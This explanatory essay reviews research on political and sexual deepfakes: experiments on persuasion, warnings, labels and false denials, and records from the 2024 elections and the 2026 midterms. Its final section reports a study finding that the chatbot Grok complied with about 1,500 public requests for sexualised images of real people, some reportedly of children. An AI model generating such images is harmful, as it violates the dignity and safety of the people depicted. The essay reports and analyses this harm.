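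Sexual deepfakes can do slightly less damage to a woman's reputation than to a man's and still do far more harm to women overall, if many more of them depict women. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) describes a study that found more than two dozen members of Congress in such deepfakes, the great majority of them women. The experiment also measured only voters' opinions, not the distress of the person shown.

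Seeing the images did not reduce participants' own political ambition, which suggests that a single image won't put off the average person. But Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Fact check*, write that sexual deepfakes of politicians such as Giorgia Meloni and Kamala Harris are discouraging women from political life. Both could be true, because most people in a survey have no plans to stand for office and so have little ambition to lose, and seeing one picture of a stranger is very different from watching months of abuse aimed at a politician one admires.

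### What better deepfakes could change

Many of the deepfakes in these experiments were poor by current standards. The 2021 videos of Pelosi and Buma had small visual glitches and used voice actors. Ching and colleagues found that quality varied widely across the studies they reviewed, and that few researchers had checked how convincing their deepfakes were before drawing conclusions from them. When an experiment finds no effect, the reason may be that its deepfake was unconvincing.

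Flaws make people trust a video less. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 365 Americans a seven-minute educational video about viruses, either as recorded or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. With both, average credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale. Neither the face nor the voice alone made a clear difference. In another experiment, credibility also fell when they laid a faint ghost image over a real recording. Viewers seem to have found the videos less credible because they looked wrong, whether or not they were fake.

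These videos date from 2023. As the flaws disappear, that loss of credibility should shrink, and people may no longer find deepfakes like Pelosi's so much less believable than real speeches. The equal results for video and text in 2020 can also be questioned, because video has improved since then, while text had no visual flaws to fix.

Warnings might also become less effective as deepfakes improve. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 30 of the people who had read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Only six mentioned the warning as a reason, while 24 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. Without any defects, some of them might have decided that the warning was wrong. But a warning can also make people notice oddities they would otherwise ignore, so it may have influenced more people than the six who mentioned it.

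Other findings depend less on how good the technology is. In the bribery experiment, the unlabelled deepfake produced an average guilt rating of 2.14 and the real recording 2.18. A more realistic deepfake could hardly have had much more effect, since at most viewers would have taken it for real. A better generator also won't make it more plausible that a president has resigned on video without any news outlet reporting it. The party differences over the Obama and Trump clips had nothing to do with deepfake quality, because those clips were real.

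The way people encounter deepfakes in experiments is a more lasting problem. Researchers pay participants to watch, and Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who couldn't answer a question about the content. On social media, most people would scroll past the video or never see it. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, found that harmful deepfakes accounted for only 0.1% of views on X. The people most likely to seek out a fake video of Pelosi may be those who already dislike her, and their opinions barely changed in the 2021 experiment. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to apply the average effect on participants to a whole electorate.

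Experiments can also underestimate the danger. Most participants saw one deepfake once, but anyone with a current generator can make dozens of different videos with the same message. The repeated viewing in the 2021 experiment is weak evidence about the effect of such videos, because people who see the same clip twice know it is the same clip. Several videos that seem independent might be more convincing, just as several witnesses are more convincing than one.

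Experiments with invented politicians may exaggerate what a deepfake could do to a national leader. Voters have known Pelosi for decades and can weigh a strange video against what they remember of her, whereas participants knew almost nothing about John Carter beyond his confession. The experiments are probably a better guide to what a deepfake could do to a council candidate whom most voters have never heard of.

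## Experiments on warnings, false denials and trust in genuine video

In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) uses the case to show that people can mistake real footage for a deepfake even when they have no political reason to.

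In experiments, general warnings about deepfakes have made people more likely to call a video fake, whether or not it is. Politicians can also gain by calling a true story fake, although the evidence for this is much stronger for written stories than for video.

### Warnings that deepfakes exist

Ternovski and colleagues ran two online experiments with Americans in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording. The other half saw a deepfake with the same words, which the researchers made by swapping in the actor's face from another recording.

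Half of each group also read a warning above the video. It said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning didn't say that this video was a deepfake.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases could be due to chance. Participants couldn't tell the videos apart without the warning, and there is no sign that it helped them do so. In signal detection terms, the warning changed their response bias but not their sensitivity.

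The other experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney. Its 1,925 participants all knew he was a Republican, and they watched a genuine 2002 clip in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Few Republicans take that position, so a viewer could reasonably wonder whether the clip was fake. The same warning raised the average rating by 0.26 points.

The warning led about one more viewer in ten to call the real Romney video a deepfake. Without the warning, 24.2% of participants agreed that it was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% with the warning. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 45.9% to 40.6%, so the warning did more than make people cautious.

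The warning also left some participants with a false belief about Romney. Those who had read it were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say it was true that he had ever supported women's access to abortion. When the researchers asked people to name any three facts about him, the share who mentioned a pro-choice position fell by only 3.1 points.

Warnings of this kind do more harm than good when fakes are rare. In the essential oils experiment, the warning raised the share of people who called the deepfake fake by 11.2 percentage points. If it had the same effects on a feed of 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake, a typical viewer would catch about two more fakes but wrongly reject about 100 more real videos.

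That calculation assumes a warning above every video. This placement is also the main weakness of the experiments, because people usually assume that a warning refers to whatever it is attached to, and some participants probably took it as a hint about the clip. A news report about deepfakes isn't attached to a particular video, such as a speech by Mitt Romney, and its readers may not see a politician on video until days later. Ternovski and colleagues didn't test how quickly the effect fades.

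Even the participants who saw no warning had already lived through years of alarming coverage. The researchers' rough search of popular American news sites in March 2021 returned 11,700 articles, and 62.5% of them used words such as "threat" or "danger". The experiments therefore measured the effect of one more warning, and the total effect of that coverage could be larger. Clark and Lewandowsky also found that a generic warning lowered belief in a real video, so the result doesn't depend on one research team or one choice of clips.

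### Labels on AI-made content

A label is more precise than a general warning because it identifies a particular item. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

On average, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A drop of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to below about 58% of it.) The effect varied with the label's wording. In the October experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In December, a label that combined a mention of AI with a warning that the image could mislead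 people lowered it by 0.34.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so a label that made people disbelieve everything would have looked like a success.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, filled that gap by including true posts and real photographs. Their 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in news posts were true. Both true and false claims came with either AI-made images or real photographs. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI-made images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

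| Type of post | How labels changed judgements, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | More people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, AI-made image | Fewer people correctly believed it |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear difference |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only how the image was made. The effects were small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. They were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones with labels (d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without), a difference that was only just statistically significant.

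It is reasonable to doubt a true claim because its picture is AI-made, since such a picture is no evidence that anything happened. True posts with AI-made images may also have been uncommon. The researchers couldn't find enough of them on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true.

The result for false claims with real photographs is more worrying. A cheapfake can be genuine footage with a false caption, and an accurate labelling system would leave it unmarked. Some viewers will take the missing label as a sign that the post is true. Wittenberg and colleagues call this risk "implied authenticity", but their experiments couldn't test it.

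Two studies of written material suggest that a label can change how much people trust a text without changing how much it persuades them. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults judged an article less accurate when it carried an AI label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was about equally persuasive whether researchers attributed it to an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

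Labels may matter more for video than these two studies suggest, because a video of a politician taking a bribe is very weak evidence if it is AI-made, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

### Teaching people to tell the difference

Useful training makes people better at telling real from fake, not just more likely to answer "fake". In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called 57% of fakes and 36% of real clips fake. A warning that raised both figures by 10 points would leave their d′ at about 0.5 and, if half the clips were fake, would not change how many answers they got right. Training that raised the first figure to 67% and lowered the second to 26% would double their d′ to about 1.1. These two outcomes would look the same in a study that showed people only fakes, because the share of fakes caught rises by 10 points in both.

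According to Ternovski and colleagues, early studies found that some kinds of training made people somewhat better at telling deepfakes from real videos. The benefit varied with people's digital literacy, political knowledge and party, and with the content of the deepfake. In one of those studies, Barari and colleagues found that informing people about deepfakes, or prompting them to think about accuracy, sometimes helped, but only somewhat. In another, by Groh and colleagues, people did not improve with practice over ten attempts.

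The face tests by Guo and colleagues had better results, but mainly when the training matched the generator. General efforts against misinformation can have the same side effect as warnings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study by Hoes and others in which three such strategies made people less likely to believe misinformation but also more suspicious of authentic information.

General warnings have led people to distrust genuine videos as well as fake ones. Training could avoid this but has not yet done so reliably for political video. Ternovski and colleagues suggest drawing people's attention to context, such as a video's source. That seems more promising than teaching them to look for strange mouths or earrings, because better generators will remove those flaws, whereas a real speech will still usually have other witnesses and recordings.

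### When a politician calls a true story fake

If warnings make people doubt real footage, a politician caught on camera might benefit from calling it fake. This is the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron predicted. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read no response. The researchers wrote these statements, modelling them on real ones.

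They tested two strategies. A politician can cast doubt by saying there is so much false and misleading information that nobody can be sure what is true. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did this when he dismissed an Amnesty International report with the words "You can forge anything these days". A politician can also rally supporters by accusing opponents of inventing the story to cause damage.

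Both strategies raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal. In February 2021, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. In the November 2022 repeat, the figures were 58% and 49%. Across the four experiments, casting doubt raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and rallying raised it by 0.21.

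Schiff and colleagues had expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party, but it raised support by 0.17 standard deviations among people from the opposing party, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own. On average, opponents moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, so the increase doesn't mean they would have voted for the politician.

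It is less clear why the denials worked, because the evidence that people believed them is mixed. Three of the experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal, but in another, which used a more direct question about whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may also have liked seeing a politician fight back, whether or not they believed the denial.

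The dividend may owe little to deepfakes or fake news. In October 2021, the researchers compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology. It was also 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before anyone had heard of deepfakes, and this experiment gives little reason to think that mentioning misinformation makes a false denial much more effective. Plain denials could themselves have become more effective now that people are used to hearing about fakes, but nobody ran the same experiment decades ago for comparison.

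Fact-checking may counter false denials. In one of the experiments, casting doubt produced a small and barely significant gain of 0.08 standard deviations, which disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim.

### Why video is harder to deny

Two of the five experiments also showed some participants the scandal on video, with the politician calling the footage a deepfake. Denials meant to cast doubt produced no clear gain in support in either experiment. Denials meant to rally supporters produced no clear gain in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

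Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. By the later experiment, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. That experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and it recruited participants through a different company. The positive result could also be due to chance, since it was the only one in four tests. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* presents growing awareness as a reason the pattern for video might change.

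The politicians' statements weren't quite equivalent, either. A politician who denies a written story only has to say that it is false, while one who calls a video a deepfake is also claiming that somebody made the effort to fabricate it. That bigger claim may be harder to believe, regardless of how much people trust video.

These results can be reconciled with the Romney experiment, in which a short warning was enough to make people doubt a genuine clip. The warning came from a source with nothing to gain, while a politician in trouble has an obvious motive to lie. The experiments also measured different things. Someone who becomes a little unsure that a video is real may still not want to vote for the person in it.

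### Denial compared with apology

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a large advantage for politicians who denied genuine video. In early 2024, they showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the video on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement, supposedly from the politician, that either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

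On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians who called the video a deepfake scored 4.39 and 4.07, while those who apologised scored 2.97 and 3.01. The overall difference was 1.22 points, roughly one standard deviation. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, by 0.94 points on another seven-point scale.

The table sets these results beside those of Schiff and colleagues.

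| Experiment | How people learned of the scandal | What the false claim was compared with | Gain from casting doubt | Gain from rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Text | No response | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Text | No response | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 | Not tested |
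| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Video | No response | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Video | No response | No clear gain | 0.14 |
| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | Video | Apology | About 1 | Not tested |

(Gains are in standard deviations. The American experiments measured support for the politician, and the German one measured perceived leadership ability.)

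The German result doesn't necessarily contradict the American ones, because an apology may itself reduce support for a politician. Slurred speech could have an innocent cause, such as illness or tiredness, and an apology gives viewers less reason to consider one. If saying nothing would have left the politicians with a score of about 4.2, then calling the video a deepfake gained them almost nothing, as in most of the American video tests, and nearly all of the gap came from the damage done by apologising. The experiment can't rule this out, because every group read a response.

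The researchers' analysis suggests that believing the video was fake accounted for only about one-sixth of the gap, or 0.20 of the 1.22 points. They got this estimate by multiplying the 0.94-point increase in belief that the video was manipulated by the 0.22-point rise in leadership score that went with each point of that belief.

Even the 0.20 is uncertain. The experiment randomized which statement people read, but not whether they believed the video was fake, and people who already thought the politician seemed competent may have been readier to believe it was. An apology also confirms that the video is real, so some of the 0.94-point difference may have come from the apology removing people's doubts rather than the deepfake claim creating them.

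Grohmann and colleagues prefer other explanations for the difference from the earlier research. They point out that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny, and that by 2024 deepfakes were more realistic and more often in the news. Both explanations are reasonable, and either could be true alongside the point about apologies. To test them, researchers would need to show people one unfamiliar video and compare the effects of a deepfake claim, an apology and silence.

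The comparison with an apology may still be the relevant one for a politician with something to hide, because journalists will usually ask for a response. Lying worked better than apologising in both studies, and the results differ mainly in the size of the advantage. The German participants had no party loyalties to these politicians and couldn't vote for them, so the advantage might be quite different among the politicians' own constituents.

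### Trust in the news

Chesney and Citron worried that people would eventually stop trusting recordings and news altogether. *New article* (Chadwick, 2020) introduced an early test of this idea, an experiment that Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari ran on 2,005 people in Britain. One group watched all of Jordan Peele's Obama video, and the others saw only a four-second or 26-second clip that left out Peele's reveal.

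Everyone was then asked whether Obama had ever called Donald Trump the name he uses in the video. The short clips left more people unsure, with 35.1% and 36.9% answering "don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. But the clips didn't fool more people, as 14.9% and 16.4% answered yes, compared with 16.9% for the full video.

People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. The researchers concluded that deceptive deepfakes reduce trust indirectly, by creating uncertainty. Seeing a deceptive clip made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, so the indirect fall in trust was only about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175). The rest of the effect was an increase of 0.005 points. Overall, people who watched a deceptive clip trusted the news about 0.01 points less than people who watched the full video, a difference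 far too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiment also had no group that watched nothing, so the clips may have made people uncertain, or Peele's explanation may have cleared up uncertainty they would otherwise have felt. The second possibility would be mildly good news for educational videos, which Chesney and Citron feared would help liars. The experiment did not test whether these viewers would doubt a genuine recording afterwards.

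Chadwick later warned readers that The Washington Post had put a headline on a summary of the study that "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

Other experiments have mostly found no effect on trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues expected politicians' false denials to lower it, but found no significant difference between denials and silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. Trust also had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of participants who read about a scandal and no response said they trusted the media.

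Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in media trust between people who read a claim that a damaging video was a deepfake and people who read an apology. Those who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). Suspecting manipulation may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the media may have had more reason to suspect that the video was fake.

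Each of these experiments tested a single video or a single denial, which is probably too little to change people's trust in the media. Years of denials might reduce that trust, but the denials might also stop working if voters get tired of a politician who calls every unwelcome recording a deepfake.

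## What records of elections and platforms show

Outside experiments, people make deepfakes for their own reasons, and most of the public never sees any particular one. Political deepfakes did little visible damage in the 2024 elections, but by the 2026 midterms American campaigns were making them openly. Sexual deepfakes are much easier to find. Researchers who sampled public conversations with the chatbot Grok over about five weeks in early 2026 found roughly 1,500 in which it had made a sexual deepfake.

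### Forecasts for 2024 and what followed

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 or 2024, and many commentators expected AI to cause havoc. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) quote predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a warning that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. Simon and Altay also cite a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

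Some of what the public feared did happen. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Donald Trump circulated an AI-made image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and Swift publicly corrected it. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to show the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates.

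The Alan Turing Institute identified AI interference in only 19 of more than 100 national elections held since 2023, according to the magazine Government Technology. The institute found no clear sign that results had deviated from what the polls predicted.

That comparison can detect only some effects. If a deepfake circulated a month before the vote and changed people's minds, the polls would have changed too, and the result would still match them. The comparison is better suited to the last-minute fakes that worried Chesney and Citron, because such fakes would appear after the final polls. Even then, an effect smaller than ordinary polling error would go unnoticed.

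The institute published that count in May 2024, before the American election. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact concluded that AI had not played an outsized role in misinformation during that campaign, and that people trying to mislead voters still mostly used older methods, such as staged or misrepresented pictures.

### Why the effects may have been small

Simon and Altay were sceptical before 2024, so they have no failed forecast to explain away. They think old research on how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people provides most of the explanation.

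Simon and Altay break down the fear of an AI "flood" into three premises. AI must increase the supply of false content more than the supply of reliable content, people must see the extra falsehoods, and the falsehoods must persuade them. They grant the first premise for the sake of argument but think the case mostly fails at the second, because voters have little attention to spare and the internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out, and producing more doesn't make others want it.

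A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only a very small effect on turnout. If 754 professionally made ads barely affect someone, one fake video probably won't do much either.

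They also doubt that realism matters much, because cheapfakes and plain lies are already good enough for an audience that likes the story. Viewers judge a video partly by who shares it. A grainy phone clip shared by the BBC will have more influence than a flawless one from an unknown account, and AI can't give that account the BBC's reputation.

I find this convincing for national general elections, where most voters have a party and have heard plenty about both candidates, but less so elsewhere. The average effect of zero is only for general elections, and party loyalty can't help voters choose between two members of the same party in a primary. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information, which is true of many local contests. The field experiments also tested ordinary campaigning, and a forged confession to a crime might work differently.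 The Elizabeth Warren experiment is some evidence that it doesn't, since the deepfake hurt her no more than an attack ad did.

Other accounts of 2024 describe different harms. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* accepts that AI changed the information landscape less than people expected, but argues that even a few fakes can deter voters at the last minute or give politicians an excuse to dismiss authentic information. One person NPR interviewed described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up". Election results would not reveal that kind of harm, which is a fair objection to judging AI by who won. But the experiments on trust in the news have so far found little sign of it.

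Simon and Altay suggest that third-person perception helps explain why the fear spread so widely.

### What the Purdue database counts

A lab at Purdue University compiled the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database to log individual political deepfakes. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) describes how the researchers adapted existing logs of AI accidents. One system they borrowed from focuses on identifiable, often physical harm, so they removed questions that didn't apply and added political and social harms. They record the harm a deepfake depicts separately from any real-world harm it caused, such as financial loss, discrimination or political interference. They started with American cases only.

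Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, used the database to study the 2024 presidential race. They classified 70 deepfakes by whether each looked realistic and whether it showed its subject in a good or bad light.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.6%, such as an invented affair ("darkfakes") | 10.1%, such as a powerful speech the candidate never gave ("glowfakes") |
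| Unrealistic | 34.8%, such as an opponent as a film villain ("foefakes") | 43.5%, such as a candidate as a superhero ("fanfakes") |

The largest group of deepfakes was both flattering and absurd. Several of these used P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram that animal control officers had put down, to rally support for Trump. About one in nine deepfakes was realistic and damaging, the kind that dominates public discussion.

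These percentages fit 69 items (8, 7, 24 and 30) rather than 70, so one was probably left out of the classification. The main finding is therefore based on about eight realistic attacks. Wack and colleagues also found that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce such attacks, but with so few attacks, they could have detected only a very large difference.

More importantly, a database of incidents contains only what somebody noticed. A picture of Trump as a superhero is obviously fake, but a convincing forgery is recorded only if someone exposes it, so the database probably undercounts the most deceptive deepfakes. Journalists may partly offset this by covering forged scandals more than superhero pictures. The percentages also don't measure how many people saw each item.

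Wack and colleagues conclude that most political deepfakes are not intended to mislead. This is a reasonable inference because most of them look unrealistic, though coders can judge a picture more easily than its maker's intentions. They add that a fake can influence people through humour or emotion without deceiving them. For example, a voter who knows that a squirrel's endorsement is fake may still warm to the candidate. If so, a count of deceptive fakes would understate the influence of political deepfakes, but that influence would be more like that of a cartoon or a campaign song, which few people regard as a threat to democracy.

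### Campaigns make their own

Political actors at first avoided generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly, according to a November 2025 study that PolitiFact describes. Many of them dropped this caution during the 2026 midterms.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million spent on them. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 by 4 September. By October the count had reached 220, with more than $137 million spent, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

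Reporters and researchers had more reason to look for AI ads in 2026, which may explain some of that increase. But closer attention is very unlikely to explain most of a rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

The project finds ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having staff flag suspicious visuals. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* quotes co-director Michael Franz, who says the team catches "the obvious deepfakes" but misses subtler uses. The total therefore undercounts AI ads, though it could overcount deepfakes because it includes ads that used AI for a background or an invented crowd. AI ads were also still a small part of the campaign, at about 1% of spending at that stage if the headline's $2 billion and the $20 million from May cover the same kinds of advertising.

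In the September count, Republican candidates and groups supporting them sponsored 80% of the ads, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. Sixty-nine percent of the ads had no AI disclaimer. By October that share had passed 70%, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The real share is probably higher, because ads with disclaimers are easier to find.

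Many of the examples reporters picked out were crude. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, below the words "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". Few viewers would take either for news footage, and Wack and colleagues would presumably call them foefakes.

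Most campaign professionals had not embraced the technique. FiftyPlusOne, a site that covers polling, describes a 2026 survey in which 59% of political consultants said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15% said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of it. In the same survey, 65% named deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI.

### The Talarico videos

Several much more realistic videos depicted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second video of a lifelike AI-generated Talarico reading and commenting on his old social media posts. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* notes that the video had an "AI GENERATED" label, which critics said was easy to miss. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, told the television station KEYT that he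 had missed the label at first.

The video used fake footage of Talarico reading real posts. Farid thought it could still reasonably count as deceptive, because watching a candidate read such posts "lands differently" from seeing them in print.

A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads that put Talarico in scenes that never happened. PolitiFact describes one in which he proclaims that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him.

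Shortly before 9 September, Talarico's opponent Ken Paxton released the realistic ad that alarmed Axios. It combined Talarico's statements about God, Christianity and biological sex, changed some wording, removed some context and had an AI-generated Talarico deliver the result.

Paxton's ad used AI to make it seem as though Talarico had given one continuous speech containing all his most controversial remarks. A voter who checked would find that Talarico had said most of it, though in other words and at other times. This differs from the usual idea of a political deepfake, in which a politician says something they never said. Campaigns have always quoted opponents selectively, and Paxton could have done that with captions. A correction to the AI version would have to explain which words were real, which were altered and what was missing, which is much harder to get across than "this is fake".

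Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. By using AI, he risked turning some of the public's general dislike of it against himself.

### What people concluded after the vote

Before the election, strategists and experts thought AI ads appeared effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that AI companies also took the risk seriously enough to set up teams to watch for trouble.

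Talarico won, and Republicans did badly in many other races. Javaid reported for NPR later that month that the ads had not swayed voters. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

The election results are weak evidence of whether AI ads work. Republicans made most of the ads and then lost many races, which could have happened if the ads were useless, if they helped a little in a very bad year for the party, or if they put voters off. To measure the effect of Paxton's ad on the Texas election, a campaign would have to show it in some randomly chosen areas and not others.

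In a smaller race in 2025, for a school board near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men published AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that the men lost. Their loss is mildly reassuring, since a deepfake ought to be most dangerous in a contest like this, where voters know little about the candidates. But perhaps the men would have lost even without the clips.

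The midterms make the most alarming forecasts harder to defend. Campaigns had tools for making realistic deepfakes, over $100 million and few federal restrictions, yet no analyst has identified a race that a deepfake clearly decided.

### Real footage called fake

The best-known recent example of people dismissing genuine images as AI is a viral 2024 claim that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake. People cited the absence of the crowd's reflection in the side of her plane, but the Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures.

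This differs somewhat from the liar's dividend that Schiff and colleagues tested, in which someone tries to escape blame. Harris had done nothing embarrassing, and the false claim came from people who wanted to make her look unpopular. The case shows that fear of deepfakes can be used for attack as well as defence. The claim was also easy to disprove because the event was so public. A secret recording of two people in an office has no crowd of witnesses, yet it is the kind of evidence a corrupt politician would most want to deny.

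In 2026, Nate Persily of Stanford University told Axios that the main harm from AI media was that bad actors could dismiss real material as fake, rather than that people would believe fakes. Axios gives no example of this from the midterms. Some cases may have gone unreported, because a politician who denies a real recording may succeed in keeping it out of the news. The over $100 million worth of AI ads is much better documented than these denials.

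### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

People used to make sexual deepfakes with one tool and publish them somewhere else. On X, users can ask Grok for an image in a public reply, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. xAI, the company behind Grok, introduced image editing in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that within weeks of that change Grok had generated millions of sexualised images of real people, including some of children.

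Three researchers at Delft University of Technology then measured how often this was still happening. X had refused their request for data, so for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected just over two million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

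An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Without those 57, the share is 2.94%.

One person made the final decisions, to spare others from seeing the images. Another person might have reached a figure somewhat different from 3%, because people don't always agree on what counts as intimate. When three researchers independently labelled a test sample of 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial but far from perfect. The 3% also includes sexualised images without nudity, so it isn't a rate for fake nudes.

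The requests came from 839 users. The 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20.3%, or about 34 each. Some users who appeared once had probably made other requests too, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations. Crest's researchers had suspected a similar concentration in England and Wales. If a small group makes most of the requests, suspending a few accounts could prevent a good deal of abuse, at least until the users open new ones.

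### Who appears in them

In the Delft data, 80.9% of the people targeted looked like women in the images, and 19.1% looked like men. An AI model classified them, and its classifications were right 99.5% of the time in a sample the researchers checked. Men make up a larger share here than in other collections of sexual deepfakes, but a much smaller share than the ten-country survey would suggest.

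Most conversations (85.9%) targeted one person. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7% and politicians 5.3%. The most frequently identified people included Donald Trump, who ranked third, and Elon Musk, who owns X.

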